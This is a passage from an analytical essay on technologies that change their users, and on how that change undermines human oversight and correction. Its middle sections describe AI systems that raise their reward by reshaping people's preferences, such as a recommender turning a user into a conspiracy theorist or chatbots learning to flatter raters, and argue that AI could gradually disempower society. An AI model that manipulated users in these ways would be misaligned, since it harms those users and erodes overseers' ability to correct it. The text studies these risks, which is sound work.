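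Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, also argue that a change in someone's values or self-image is not wrong in itself. Divorce and bereavement change people too. Leentjens and colleagues would ask whether patients find the change from deep brain stimulation disruptive or liberating. That is a humane question, but the implant has already changed the patient who answers it.

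### Before or after?

The simplest rule is to judge a technology by what people wanted before it changed them. This protects them from a company that would rather change what its customers want than improve its product. But it also blocks growth. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes his long struggle over whether to adopt a child. He didn't want to lose time with his friends, but he had seen other people become parents and come to value time with their child more. If we always went by present values, nobody would become a parent without already wanting a parent's life, and a child who hated reading lessons would never have to learn to read.

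It is also unclear how far back the rule should go. Pettigrew imagines a woman, Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician but has recently lost all interest in music and taken up physics. Friends ask her to join a band on the same day that a university offers her a place. If earlier preferences have authority because they are earlier, she should join the band.

The opposite rule is to ask people afterwards, since they have to live with the result. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed such a test for nudges, policies that steer people's choices without forbidding any of them. A nudge passes if it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". But *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) explains that Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul later worried about nudges that change people's values. People might approve of such a nudge only because it had changed their values.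 By the same test, a manipulative product would score better the more thoroughly it manipulated its users.

Later approval can mislead even if nobody manipulates anyone. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Deborah has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, her child won't face that risk. She knows that if she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and wouldn't swap them for the healthy child she might have had. She would then be glad she went ahead, but that is a poor reason not to wait.

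Sometimes people will regret whichever option they choose, because the choice affects what they later want. Cheragh could write a novel that meets her present standards, but writing it would raise her standards, and she would then wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had.

### A weighted average of selves

Pettigrew proposes that a person should choose by a weighted average of how their past, present and future selves value each outcome. He treats the person as a group of these selves, with the present one making decisions on the group's behalf. Future selves deserve weight because they will live with the consequences, and past selves may deserve some if they made sacrifices for the present self.

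Suppose someone is considering a companion chatbot. Compared with a life without it, their present self rates a life with it at −10, but the self they would become rates it at +20. If the later self has weight *w* and the present self has the rest, the chatbot is worth

−10(1 − w) + 20w

This is positive when *w* is above one third. So someone who gives the two selves equal weight should get the chatbot, and someone who gives the later self a quarter of the weight should not.

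The weighted average avoids the extremes of the two simpler rules, but the answer can depend on the weights. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a summary for general readers published by Open for Debate, Pettigrew accepts that his argument leaves "a lot of wiggle room" about what the weights should be. The average also assumes that a unit of value means the same to both selves, which is hard to check.

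For technology, the biggest difficulty is that a company can influence the ratings. If it makes the chatbot so absorbing that the later self rates it +90, the chatbot passes whenever *w* is above one tenth. The present self's opinion hasn't changed, but it now counts for much less in the total. A manipulated self's rating could be given less weight, but that requires a separate test for manipulation by the company.

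### Wanting to want something else

People also have preferences about their own preferences. Pettigrew's character Giang values seriousness and has no time for jokes, but would like to care about seriousness a little less. He has a higher-order preference for being more like his friend Gail. Many participants in the phone experiment described in the previous section likewise used their phones a great deal and wished they didn't. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit proposed something close to using such preferences as the standard. A technology would then be good for people if it moved them towards the preferences they would like to have.

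Judging a technology by what its users want to want works well for a habit they regret, but badly when the technology changes both what they want and what they want to want. A new parent may come to want family life and approve of wanting it, just as they used to want a life without children and approve of that. Appealing to what they want to want to want may not help, because that could change too.

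Pettigrew also doubts that higher-order preferences deserve priority. Someone who enjoys reality television and wishes they preferred Handel has two conflicting preferences. They could learn to like Handel, but they could just as reasonably decide that the wish was snobbery and drop it.

### Welfare without preferences

Another approach is to set preferences aside and judge a technology by its effect on welfare, perhaps by measuring people's health, knowledge and friendships. This is a sensible way to judge leaded petrol, because its harm did not depend on what anyone wanted.

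The approach is less useful when people disagree about what belongs on the list. Whoever writes it has to decide whether a good sense of direction matters in itself, and a committee that grew up with satellite navigation may not think to include it. *Future imperfect* (Le Grand, 2018) reports a related criticism, that governments arbitrarily favour one set of a person's preferences over another when they use automatic pension enrolment or smoking bans to improve people's future well-being.

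Pettigrew considers a more ambitious version, in which some things really are more valuable than others and people's wants reflect their opinions about which. On this view, Blandine has changed her mind about whether music is worthwhile, but we still need to know which of her opinions to trust. Trusting the later one makes sense if she changed her mind through learning, because it is then better informed. Similarly, if you were certain that tomorrow you would be 70 percent confident of rain on Saturday, you might as well be 70 percent confident now. Pettigrew abandons this as a general rule because it is too strict. Opinions can change without learning, as the Parkinson's patient's opinion about money did when he was treated with electrodes.

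### Can people judge a change before it happens?

Most of these standards require some idea of what life will be like after the change. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people sometimes can't have one, because some experiences change what a person values and the person can't know what those experiences are like without having them. Her best-known example is becoming a parent. The problem she describes goes beyond uncertainty about the future. If people can't tell what an outcome would be like for them, they can't give it a value, so they can't weigh it against the alternatives.

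One reply is to treat the value itself as uncertain. Someone may not know how they will feel about a companion chatbot, but they can ask people who have used one for a year. If about 70 percent of people like them rate it at +20 and 30 percent at −30, its expected value is

(0.7 × 20) − (0.3 × 30) = 5

Paul answers that a decision made this way would be inauthentic, because it would rest on what happened to strangers rather than on the person's own sense of what matters. She suggests asking instead whether one wants to discover what the new life is like.

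Authenticity may matter to someone deciding whether to have a child, but it matters less to an official who is deciding for a million people and has to rely on statistics anyway. But a new technology may have no statistics, because nobody has used it for long enough. The ratings in this example also come from people who have already changed. The reply shows how to estimate what later selves will think, but not how much their opinion should count.

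### An AI system that can change its judge

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) put the problem into mathematical form in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They began with a Markov decision process, a standard model of an AI system making a series of decisions. Each time the system acts, the world moves to a new state and a reward function scores the step. The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, is the one with the highest expected total score.

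In the standard model the reward function never changes. Carroll and colleagues let it depend on the person's cognitive state, *θ*, which includes anything that affects how they judge events, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Their model has five parts:

- *S*, the possible states of the world
- *Θ*, the possible cognitive states of the person
- *A*, the actions open to the AI system
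- *T*(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ when the system takes action *a* in states *s* and *θ*
- *R*_θ(s, a, s′), the score that a person in cognitive state *θ* gives to that move

The system's actions can therefore change the scores it will get later. To say which policy is best, its designers first have to choose the cognitive state whose preferences will determine the scores.

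In one of the researchers' examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out disliking them and scores each showing at −100. After one showing he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores each further showing at +100, but he returns to normal if the system does nothing. Suppose that doing nothing always scores 0. These are the totals over ten steps:

| Who does the scoring | Always show conspiracy theories | Always do nothing |
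|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + (9 × 100) = 800 | 0 |
| Bob as he was at the start | 10 × −100 = −1,000 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | 0 |

Over three or more steps, a system that maximises Bob's score at each step will turn him into a conspiracy theorist, because the later gains outweigh the initial −100. A system that maximises his original score will leave him alone.

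Most readers will side with the original Bob. But suppose the system instead offers piano lessons to a child who hates the first lesson, loves the rest, and loses interest if the lessons stop. The numbers are the same as in Bob's case, yet many people would now side with the child's later preferences. Carroll and colleagues also note that the influence can look desirable when the same mathematics is given a different story. We can use the model to work out what follows from judging by a particular set of preferences, but not to decide which set should be the judge.

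Using the person's original scores can also cause problems besides blocking growth. If Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would try to keep him one. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that followed his original scores would push him to become a poet and keep him one, even though by then he would score every step at −10.

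Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives for such a system:

| Objective | Whose scores count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Often rewards changing the person |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can entrench old wants or make the person miserable |
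| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people change for the better, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the system may not affect how they change | Often allows little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Limits what the system can do, and can still favour clickbait |
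| Privileged reward | Those the designers consider correct | The designers may choose badly |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Often allows only doing nothing |

They found that every objective either risked unwanted influence or was too cautious to be practical. They also argue that some existing methods resemble the riskier objectives. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time are closest to real-time reward. The usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare finished answers, is more like final reward and may encourage a chatbot to flatter the people who rate it.

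The researchers' ParetoUD rule lets a system act only if the person would consider the result at least as good as inaction under every set of wants they could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for one set of wants without making it worse for another. Piped water would probably pass this kind of test, since hardly anyone would rather carry buckets, before or after getting used to taps. The companion chatbot would fail because the present self rates it at −10. The piano lessons would also fail, which suggests that the test is too strict to use as a general rule. But a technology that passes has a strong case, because the dispute about whose wants should count no longer matters.

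The examples are tiny and invented, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also assumed that designers know every set of preferences a person could have and how each might arise. Real designers don't, so their task is harder. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without having settled which preferences should count.

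### Limiting how much a system may change people

A designer could also accept that a system will change people, and limit how much it changes them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes this as "bounded influence". It compares the preferences people would be expected to have under the system with those they would have under a baseline, such as a simpler system or none at all. It then limits both the gap between the two at any moment and the sum of the gaps over the whole period.

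For example, suppose a survey scores people's taste for very short videos from 0 to 100. Without a new app the score would stay at 20, but the app raises it by 2 points a month. A regulator limits the gap between the actual score and 20 to 10 points in any month, and the sum of the monthly gaps to 60 points. After five months the gap is 10 and the sum is 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 + 10 = 30, so the app has to stop raising the score. If the gap then stays at 10, the sum reaches 60 after eight months, and the app must bring the score back to 20 or break the limit.

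Kanwal and Tran intend the monthly limit to control the speed of change, but their formula only limits how far people are from the baseline. An app that raised the score by 10 points in its first month would pass. To control speed, the regulator would have to limit how much the gap grows each month. The formula also compares expected values, so with a simple score like this one, an app equally likely to raise or lower someone's score by 15 points would show no gap.

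These faults in the formula look fixable, but choosing the baseline is harder. If the regulator compares the app with a rival that also raises the score by 2 points a month, the gap is always zero and the app passes, however much people change. Kanwal and Tran leave the choice open and say it should depend on the setting. For teaching software, the right comparison might be a human tutor, who is supposed to change what students care about. They also accept that comparing a system against no intervention is not enough when people's existing preferences are part of the problem, as with addiction or discrimination. A strict limit on preference change could restrict how much a program helps people give up gambling.

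For a technology that is already widespread, even "no intervention" is ambiguous. A teenager without TikTok whose classmates all use it will pick up some of their tastes, so comparing users with that teenager would understate the app's effect. A teenager in a world without TikTok would be a better comparison, but researchers cannot survey one.

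## Why oversight weakens as users change

Overseers of a technology have to notice a harm, judge it and correct it. A technology that changes its users can interfere with each of these steps in a different way. Overseers also need something to compare its users with, so a teenager who had grown up without TikTok would be useful to anyone overseeing the platform.

### Fewer people to compare with

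People often notice a technology's effects by comparing users with non-users, but non-users become scarce as the technology spreads. Suppose a tool lowers scores on a test by 5 points, and scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. Researchers test 1,000 people chosen at random. If half of them use the tool, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 2 points, so the loss is obvious. If 99 percent use it, the sample contains only about ten non-users and the margin grows to about 9 points, so the researchers could easily attribute the same loss to chance.

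Researchers could search for more non-users, but the few who remain are unusual. People who still navigate by paper map may do so because they are good at it, which would exaggerate the harm of satellite navigation, or because they seldom go anywhere new, which would hide it. Taking the device away from a random group of drivers avoids this problem, but it shows how drivers manage after losing the device, not how they would have managed without ever having it.

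Older people can remember what things were like before, but those memories are lost when they die. In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described a problem he called shifting baselines. Each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal and measured any decline from there. If a stock falls by 30 percent during each of three successive careers, it ends up at about a third of its original size, but no scientist has seen it fall by more than 30 percent.

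Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues looked for this effect in 2005 by interviewing 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest fishers named about five times as many depleted species as the youngest. On their best days, some of the oldest had caught 25 times as many Gulf grouper as the youngest had on theirs.

Changes in skills and norms leave fewer traces than changes in fish stocks or pollution. Fisheries scientists can look up old catch records, and Clair Patterson used Greenland ice to measure lead levels from before the age of petrol. An old exam paper shows what schools once expected of students, but hardly anyone in 1980 recorded how well ordinary drivers knew their own town. Some changes in skills and norms don't matter, but people can decide that only if they know a change has happened.

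### Good work from weaker workers

Judging a tool's output takes skill, and using the tool may weaken that skill. Managers and teachers can easily miss the loss of skill because most of the work they see was done with the tool's help.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, measured how misleading assisted work can be. They gave 124 American graduates logic puzzles in which five clues determine the order of six objects. Participants worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, and then alone again. Two groups could ask a simulated AI for help, and it always revealed the correct position of one object per request. Participants lost 0.1 points per request in one of these groups and 0.18 in the other. The third group had no help.

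The researchers used people's speed in the middle phase, measured in correctly placed objects per minute, to predict their speed when they worked alone afterwards. The prediction was 0.22 too high for people who had asked for help and 0.15 too low for those who had not. So among people who seemed equally fast in the middle phase, those who had used help were later about a tenth slower on average.

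The help may not have caused this difference, because participants chose whether to ask for it. Of the 82 who could ask, 33 never did, and those who asked may have been slower learners. The difference between randomly assigned groups was weaker and could be due to chance. Speed rose by 1.95 objects per minute in the group without help and by 1.32 in the group with cheap help. Nearly everyone improved, so the study found at most slower learning, not a loss of skill. How often people asked for help did not predict how much they improved, but those who spent more time thinking before they asked improved slightly more.

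Strömberg and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a much larger study of 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. They estimated that students who adopted AI got higher homework marks and lower marks in closed-book exams (cited in Trattner, 2026, *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*).

Solving a problem differs from checking someone else's answer, though. Trattner, who is interested in how people decide whether a claim they read online is true, describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues in which people judged claims more accurately with an AI's help. Their accuracy before they got help did not detectably improve from one session to the next, and their accuracy on new claims just after using the AI declined over the weeks. The study had no group that went without AI, so it can't show what caused the decline.

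Trattner proposes an experiment that could. It would randomly assign people to one of four activities:

- reading an AI's verdict on a claim before giving their own
- seeing the AI's evidence and giving their own verdict before reading the AI's
- checking claims without AI
- doing something unrelated

After a delay, everyone would judge new claims without AI. Comparing the AI groups with the people who did something unrelated would show whether using the AI taught them anything, and comparing the AI groups with those who practised without AI would show whether the AI users missed out on useful practice.

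Surveys of users can also mislead because satisfaction can rise for several reasons. Suppose 60 percent of a product's users are satisfied in its first year and 80 percent in its fifth. The maker may have improved the product, the unhappy users may have left, or the users may have come to want what it provides. Researchers could rule out the loss of unhappy users by following the same people for all five years, and could rule out improvements to the product by giving some of them an unchanged version. If the users' wants had changed, the researchers would still face the previous section's question of whether the earlier or later wants should count.

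### Why each person stops checking

People who are still able to check an AI's work may not bother. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, the information researcher Angjelin Hila models this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by accepting the AI's output as it is, but everyone would be better off if they all checked. The payoff to someone who accepts it is

P(n)/C + r·n

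*n* is the number of people who accept the output without checking, *P(n)* is the quality of their work, *C* is the effort the work takes, and *r* is the gain from each person who works the same way. The model adapts Arthur's model of competing technologies, but here quality eventually falls as more people stop checking, because errors spread and people become worse at spotting them.

Suppose 100 colleagues use the same AI. Checking its work takes 25 units of effort and gives a quality of 95. Accepting it unchecked takes 10 units of effort and gives a quality of 90, minus 0.6 for each person who accepts. Each person who makes the same choice adds 0.02.

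| | Everyone else checks | Everyone else accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **You check** | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| **You accept** | 9.0 | 5.0 |

Accepting pays better whatever the others do, so everyone accepts and ends up with 5.0 instead of 5.8. The quality of the work falls from 95 to 30, but the workers don't lose much because they also save effort. Most of the harm may fall on the people who use their work. (Dividing quality by effort is a strong assumption. It treats half the quality for half the effort as equally good, which might be true of a routine memo but not of a bridge inspection.)

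In Hila's model, people also change how they use AI depending on how much they trust it, how many errors they notice and how tiresome checking is. This can make carelessness reinforce itself. Suppose an AI gets 20 out of 500 answers wrong. Someone who carefully checks half of the answers will find about 10 errors, while someone who checks one in 20 will find about one. The second person may conclude that the AI is more reliable than it is, and check even less.

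Hila assumes, rather than measures, the payoffs that create the dilemma and the decline in quality as use spreads. The experiments give some support to the idea that individuals can learn less or lose skill, but they don't show errors building up across a profession or a society. Hila also thinks other outcomes are possible, since a minority might keep checking or institutions might require people to show where their information came from.

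### Correction when everyone depends on the tool

People who depend on a technology may oppose its withdrawal, as users of GPT-4o did. They may do so even if they know it does harm, and they may have good reasons, because they would suffer the hardship of giving it up. So a government that wants to restrict a technology will face much more opposition once most voters use it.

Regulators may also depend on the technology they oversee. Suppose a firm's reports contain 1,000 faults, and the AI system it uses to check them misses 10 percent, or 100. An inspector who also misses 10 percent, independently of the AI system, would leave about 10. An inspector who relies entirely on the same system would probably miss the same 100, and may be reassured that the two reviews agree. Real inspectors would probably fall somewhere in between, since they can use the system differently and may notice some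 faults themselves.

### When institutions need people less

Even people who notice a harm and judge it correctly may lose the power to do anything about it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could cause this across a whole society without any sudden takeover. Their argument has six premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
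2. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also because these systems need human labour and thought.
3. If AI takes over that work, both kinds of influence will weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful results, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to others, as when a rich company uses its money to change the law.
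6. If all of them drift away from what people want, people could end up unable to influence them or even to meet their basic needs.

The second premise is the most important. Wages have made up about 60 percent of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy. A government that relies on human soldiers and police has to consider that they might refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to a rentier state, which needs its citizens less because it lives on income such as oil revenue.

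The argument holds even if people don't change, but a loss of skill would make the problem worse. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI systems what laws to pass and even what the existing law is. Officials might need more AI to review the AI's decisions. Rapid economic growth could also hide people's loss of influence, and there is no outside reference point for measuring that loss.

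They also argue that fixing one system can leave people more exposed to another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government pays everyone an income from the profits. People can still buy food, but they now rely on the government for their income, and it no longer needs their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about the future, and the historical evidence for it is disputed. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries with more oil tended to be less democratic. Ten years later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Pensioners also fit the argument poorly, because most do little paid work but politicians court them for their votes. So people can keep their political influence without being economically useful, at least in a society where most other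 people still are.

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions the argument's first premise, that institutions serve people well enough today for people to correct them when they go wrong. If that premise is false, the rest of the argument and any proposals based on it need re-examining. The objection is fair, but it isn't reassuring, because institutions that already ignore people may be harder to correct.

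In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but omit feedback that would slow it down. Jedlička argues that a smooth decline is unlikely because people protest, form movements and fight over new technologies. The objection is a little unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest and argue that AI could help governments predict and suppress it. History supports Jedlička's claim that people resist, but it doesn't show that they usually win. Dutch parents helped make their streets safer, but the people of Cincinnati who wanted to limit the speed of cars lost the vote.

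### Does slow adoption leave time to correct mistakes?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform society because people and organisations change slowly, however fast AI improves. Electricity took nearly 40 years to make factories much more productive, because owners first had to redesign them around production lines. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

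People use AI much more now, but Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. They also think institutions need serious reform, so they don't assume time alone will solve the problem.

A slow change in users can be harder to notice than a fast one, even though slow adoption gives researchers more time to gather evidence and governments more time to act on it. If a skill declines by half in two years, almost everyone will remember what it used to be like, but if the decline takes forty years, most of the people who remember will have retired. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that a slow transformation can still differ in kind from earlier ones, so past success in adapting may be a poor guide to future success.

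Narayanan and Kapoor argue that self-driving car companies that took safety seriously have done better, partly because crashes are easy to trace to a company and regulators can take away its licence. In social media, they write, competition did not produce the same result and regulators were slow to act, and one reason is that it is very hard to show that a platform caused a particular harm. Changes in skills, wants and norms are more like the harms of social media than like car crashes, so slow adoption is less reassuring for user-changing technologies than for cars.

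### Experienced users and independent checks

Experience with a technology can also make people better at judging it. In 1986, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to two patients at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, and both later died. After the first accident, the manufacturer's engineers tested the machine but could not reproduce the fault. After the second, the hospital's physicist and the machine's operator worked out how to trigger it. The operator was so used to entering prescriptions that she could correct a typing mistake within seconds, which was too fast for the software. Someone unfamiliar with the machine would probably have typed too slowly to find the fault.

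This case is a strong objection to the idea that use always weakens oversight, because the investigation needed the operator's long experience. But her experience had not affected the evidence of harm. The patients had serious injuries, and instruments could measure the dose. If years of using the machine had made its operators think radiation burns were normal, their skill at the keyboard would have been much less useful.

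Tools can also strengthen checking. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a person who has to approve every decision an AI makes will tend to rubber-stamp them. They prefer other safeguards, such as audits, automatic monitoring and formal verification, which people already use on code written by AI. In formal verification, someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what a program must do. A person or an AI then writes a mathematical proof that the program meets it, and a separate program checks whether every step of the proof follows from the rules. The result doesn't depend on how convincing the proof looks or how tired the reader is, so even programmers who had become bad at finding errors could rely on it.

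Programmers would still have to write the right specification. Suppose it requires only that a program return a list of names in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet it. The specification also has to require that the sorted list contain the same names as the original. To notice that this requirement is missing, a programmer has to understand what the program is for.

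Oversight can therefore survive changes in users if at least one check does not depend on judgement altered by the technology. Adding another check is not enough by itself, as the example of the two reviews showed. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool made by the company Epic to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly repeating the doctor's conclusion. Comparing its predictions with which patients had sepsis exposed the problem.

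Testing people without the tool can show whether they still have a skill, provided that somebody still knows what a good answer looks like. No measurement can show what people ought to want, so the best evidence about preferences and norms may come from people the technology has hardly affected, or from records made before it spread. To find out whether AI had changed its students' idea of cheating, a school would need to know what students counted as cheating before they had AI, and most schools probably never asked.

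## Governing a technology before it is widely adopted

A school that has not yet introduced AI can still ask its students what they count as cheating and test how well they write without help. If it then tries AI and dislikes the results, the school can stop using it fairly easily. Once most students depend on AI, it is harder both to gather this information and to stop using AI.

David Collingridge, whose dilemma of control the first section described, advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct instead of spending this early period trying to improve their predictions, which he expected to fail. He meant, as Croy quotes him, that people can discover a mistake "quickly and cheaply", that it does little damage, and that they can fix it quickly and at little expense.

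### One large power station or ten small ones

Electricity supply was one of Collingridge's cases. According to Genus and Stirling, he argued that a system of many small units leaves far more options open than a system of a few very large ones, although the large ones may produce electricity more cheaply.

Suppose planners expect a country to need 1,000 more megawatts in ten years. One large power station would cost £1 billion and take ten years to build. Ten small ones would cost £120 million each, or £1.2 billion in total, and each would take a year to build. If the forecast is right, the large station saves £200 million. If the country turns out to need only 300 megawatts, the planners can stop after three small stations and spend £640 million less than the large one would have cost. The large station is cheaper on average only if the forecast has at least a 76 percent chance of being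 right.

Collingridge also noticed that forecasts of electricity demand can be self-fulfilling. Planners think a shortage would be the worst mistake, so they forecast high demand and build too much capacity. Consumers get used to plentiful electricity and use more of it, and the planners conclude that they were right. Genus and Stirling report that he called this the hedging circle.

Collingridge thought a technology would be hard to correct if it took a long time to build, came in large units, needed a lot of capital and depended on specialised infrastructure. He found these features in nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. A phone app has hardly any of them. Its maker can change it overnight, and a user can delete it in seconds. But if the app has replaced a skill, relearning that skill may take months. Anyone applying his criteria to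 a technology that changes its users should therefore also ask how long those users would need to recover.

Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that people can't decide how much to pay for without predicting something. In 1908 nobody could have budgeted for monitoring exhaust fumes. He also thinks it can be reasonable to accept less flexibility when a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS. He would therefore ask only that some of the alternatives under development be easy to correct. The objection is fair, since even the choice between power stations required a guess about how likely the forecast was to be wrong, but that guess can be rough. Planners who think the forecast is about as likely to be wrong as right should build small, whether the chance is 40 percent or 60.

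### What is it worth to be able to turn back?

Economists can put a value on this kind of flexibility. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered decisions that are hard to reverse, such as whether to develop wild land.

Suppose a new technology will last ten years. It has an 80 percent chance of bringing a benefit of 10 a year and a 20 percent chance of doing harm of 20 a year. After one year, people will know which.

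| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now with no way back | 10 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20) | 40 |
| Wait a year, learn the truth, then decide | 0.8 × 9 × 10 | 72 |
| Adopt now and be able to stop after a year at no cost | (0.8 × 10 × 10) − (0.2 × 20) | 76 |

Adopting now is a good bet even if it is irreversible, but waiting is much better. People who wait give up a year of likely benefits but avoid the risk of ten years of harm. Adopting now with the ability to stop is better still, because people get the first year's likely benefits and risk only one year of harm.

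Stopping usually involves some loss, though. If stopping meant a loss of 20, the last option would be worth 72, the same as waiting. If the loss were larger, waiting would be better, provided people could learn the truth in the meantime.

Waiting has extra value when people can learn from it, which Arrow and Fisher called the quasi-option value. It is 36 in this example, because people who know the truth can avoid a 20 percent chance of nine years of harm. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, compare it to a tax that should count against any irreversible choice. They also point out that waiting can still be a mistake. If the chance of a good outcome were above about 95 percent, it would be better to adopt at once, even if adoption could not be reversed.

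### When people learn nothing by waiting

Waiting a year is worthwhile only if people learn more during that year. Collingridge argued that they often don't, because a technology's social effects appear only when people use it. If nobody learns anything, adopting a year later has the same odds but only nine years left, so it is worth 9 × 4 = 36, which is less than the 40 from adopting now.

Fisher and Hanemann distinguish between information that people can get without going ahead with a project and information that they can get only by going ahead. An oil company, for example, has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the coast of California. Fisher and Hanemann thought such cases were unusual, since biologists can study a forest's plants without anyone cutting it down. Such cases are probably normal for technologies that change their users. Researchers can test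 a navigation app for faults before its release, but they can't find out what ten years of use does to a driver's sense of direction unless some drivers use it for that long.

They don't need every driver to try the technology, however. If 1 percent of the population tries it for a year and can then stop, the expected value is about 72, almost the same as if people could learn the truth by waiting. A small reversible trial therefore provides most of the value of caution, even when waiting alone provides none.

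The trial doesn't have to be very reliable. If it revealed a harmful technology only half the time, it would still be worth about 54. It would beat immediate adoption if it caught more than one harmful technology in nine, ignoring the cost of running it and the chance that it wrongly condemns a good one.

The length of the trial matters more. Each extra year of waiting for the result reduces expected benefits by 8, so a five-year trial would be worth only about 40, no more than adopting the technology at the start without a trial. Many changes in skills and norms take at least five years to appear.

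### How fast should adoption grow?

Some economists conclude that people should adopt AI faster. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that if regulators learn about AI's harms only from real-world use, faster adoption will reveal those harms sooner. The argument is stronger if adoption is reversible; in the table, too, the best option is to adopt and be able to stop. But adoption that is reversible in the first month may not be in the fifth year, after users have lost the skills they would need to go back. Gans has also recommended a more cautious approach, arguing in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) for more small-scale experiments to find harms while it is still possible to limit the damage.

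Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume instead that society learns about the risks over time. In their model, adoption should start slowly and speed up later. They also find that if the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a firm may expand a technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. For example, a regulator might plan to allow 1 percent of the population to use a product in the first year, 5 percent in the second and 20 percent in the third, but keep the cap at 5 percent if the early results were worrying. The firm may always expand more slowly than the cap allows, which is useful because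 it may know about dangers that the regulator has not discovered.

They prove that no other rule does better in the worst case, whatever the firm knows privately, and that the regulator would have no reason to abandon the limit later. But in their model a technology that harms society also hurts the firm, although the firm gives the harm less weight. A firm that profits from a harmful product would expand as fast as the limit allowed, so the limit would be only as good as the regulator's own evidence.

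Regulators already use a similar tool, the regulatory sandbox, in which a firm may test a product on a limited scale under supervision. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) argues that the sandbox's limits should change only when the regulator's own view of the product's safety changes. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that the regulator first decide whether to release an AI system or test it in a sandbox, and then use the results to release or withdraw it. They prefer this to a tax on risky systems because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what each of them expects.

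### Staged release with a comparison group

A sandbox shows what happens to users, but not what would have happened to them without the technology. A government could find out by choosing 40 towns and allowing the technology in 20 of them, picked by lot, three years before the rest.

Trials should randomly assign whole towns rather than individuals, because people can suffer when those around them adopt something. Figures from the student experiment described earlier imply that a trial comparing users with non-users on the same campus would show that four weeks of TikTok made users $55 better off. A trial comparing campuses with and without TikTok would show that it made users $24 worse off.

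Staged release can detect changes in skills, habits and local norms that appear within the three years. It will miss slower changes and any that depend on the whole country adopting the technology, such as employers everywhere starting to expect people to use it. With only 40 towns, it may also miss small effects, because towns already differ from one another. People in the later towns may also get the technology early, which would be much easier with an app than with a new tram system.

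The main drawback is delay. If the technology in the worked example were good, keeping it from half the population would lose 5 a year. Residents of the later towns might reasonably resent this, and politicians would be tempted to end the trial early. The comparison ends once the later towns have the technology, so researchers who wanted to study slower effects would need to pay a few towns to wait longer.

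### Following users for years

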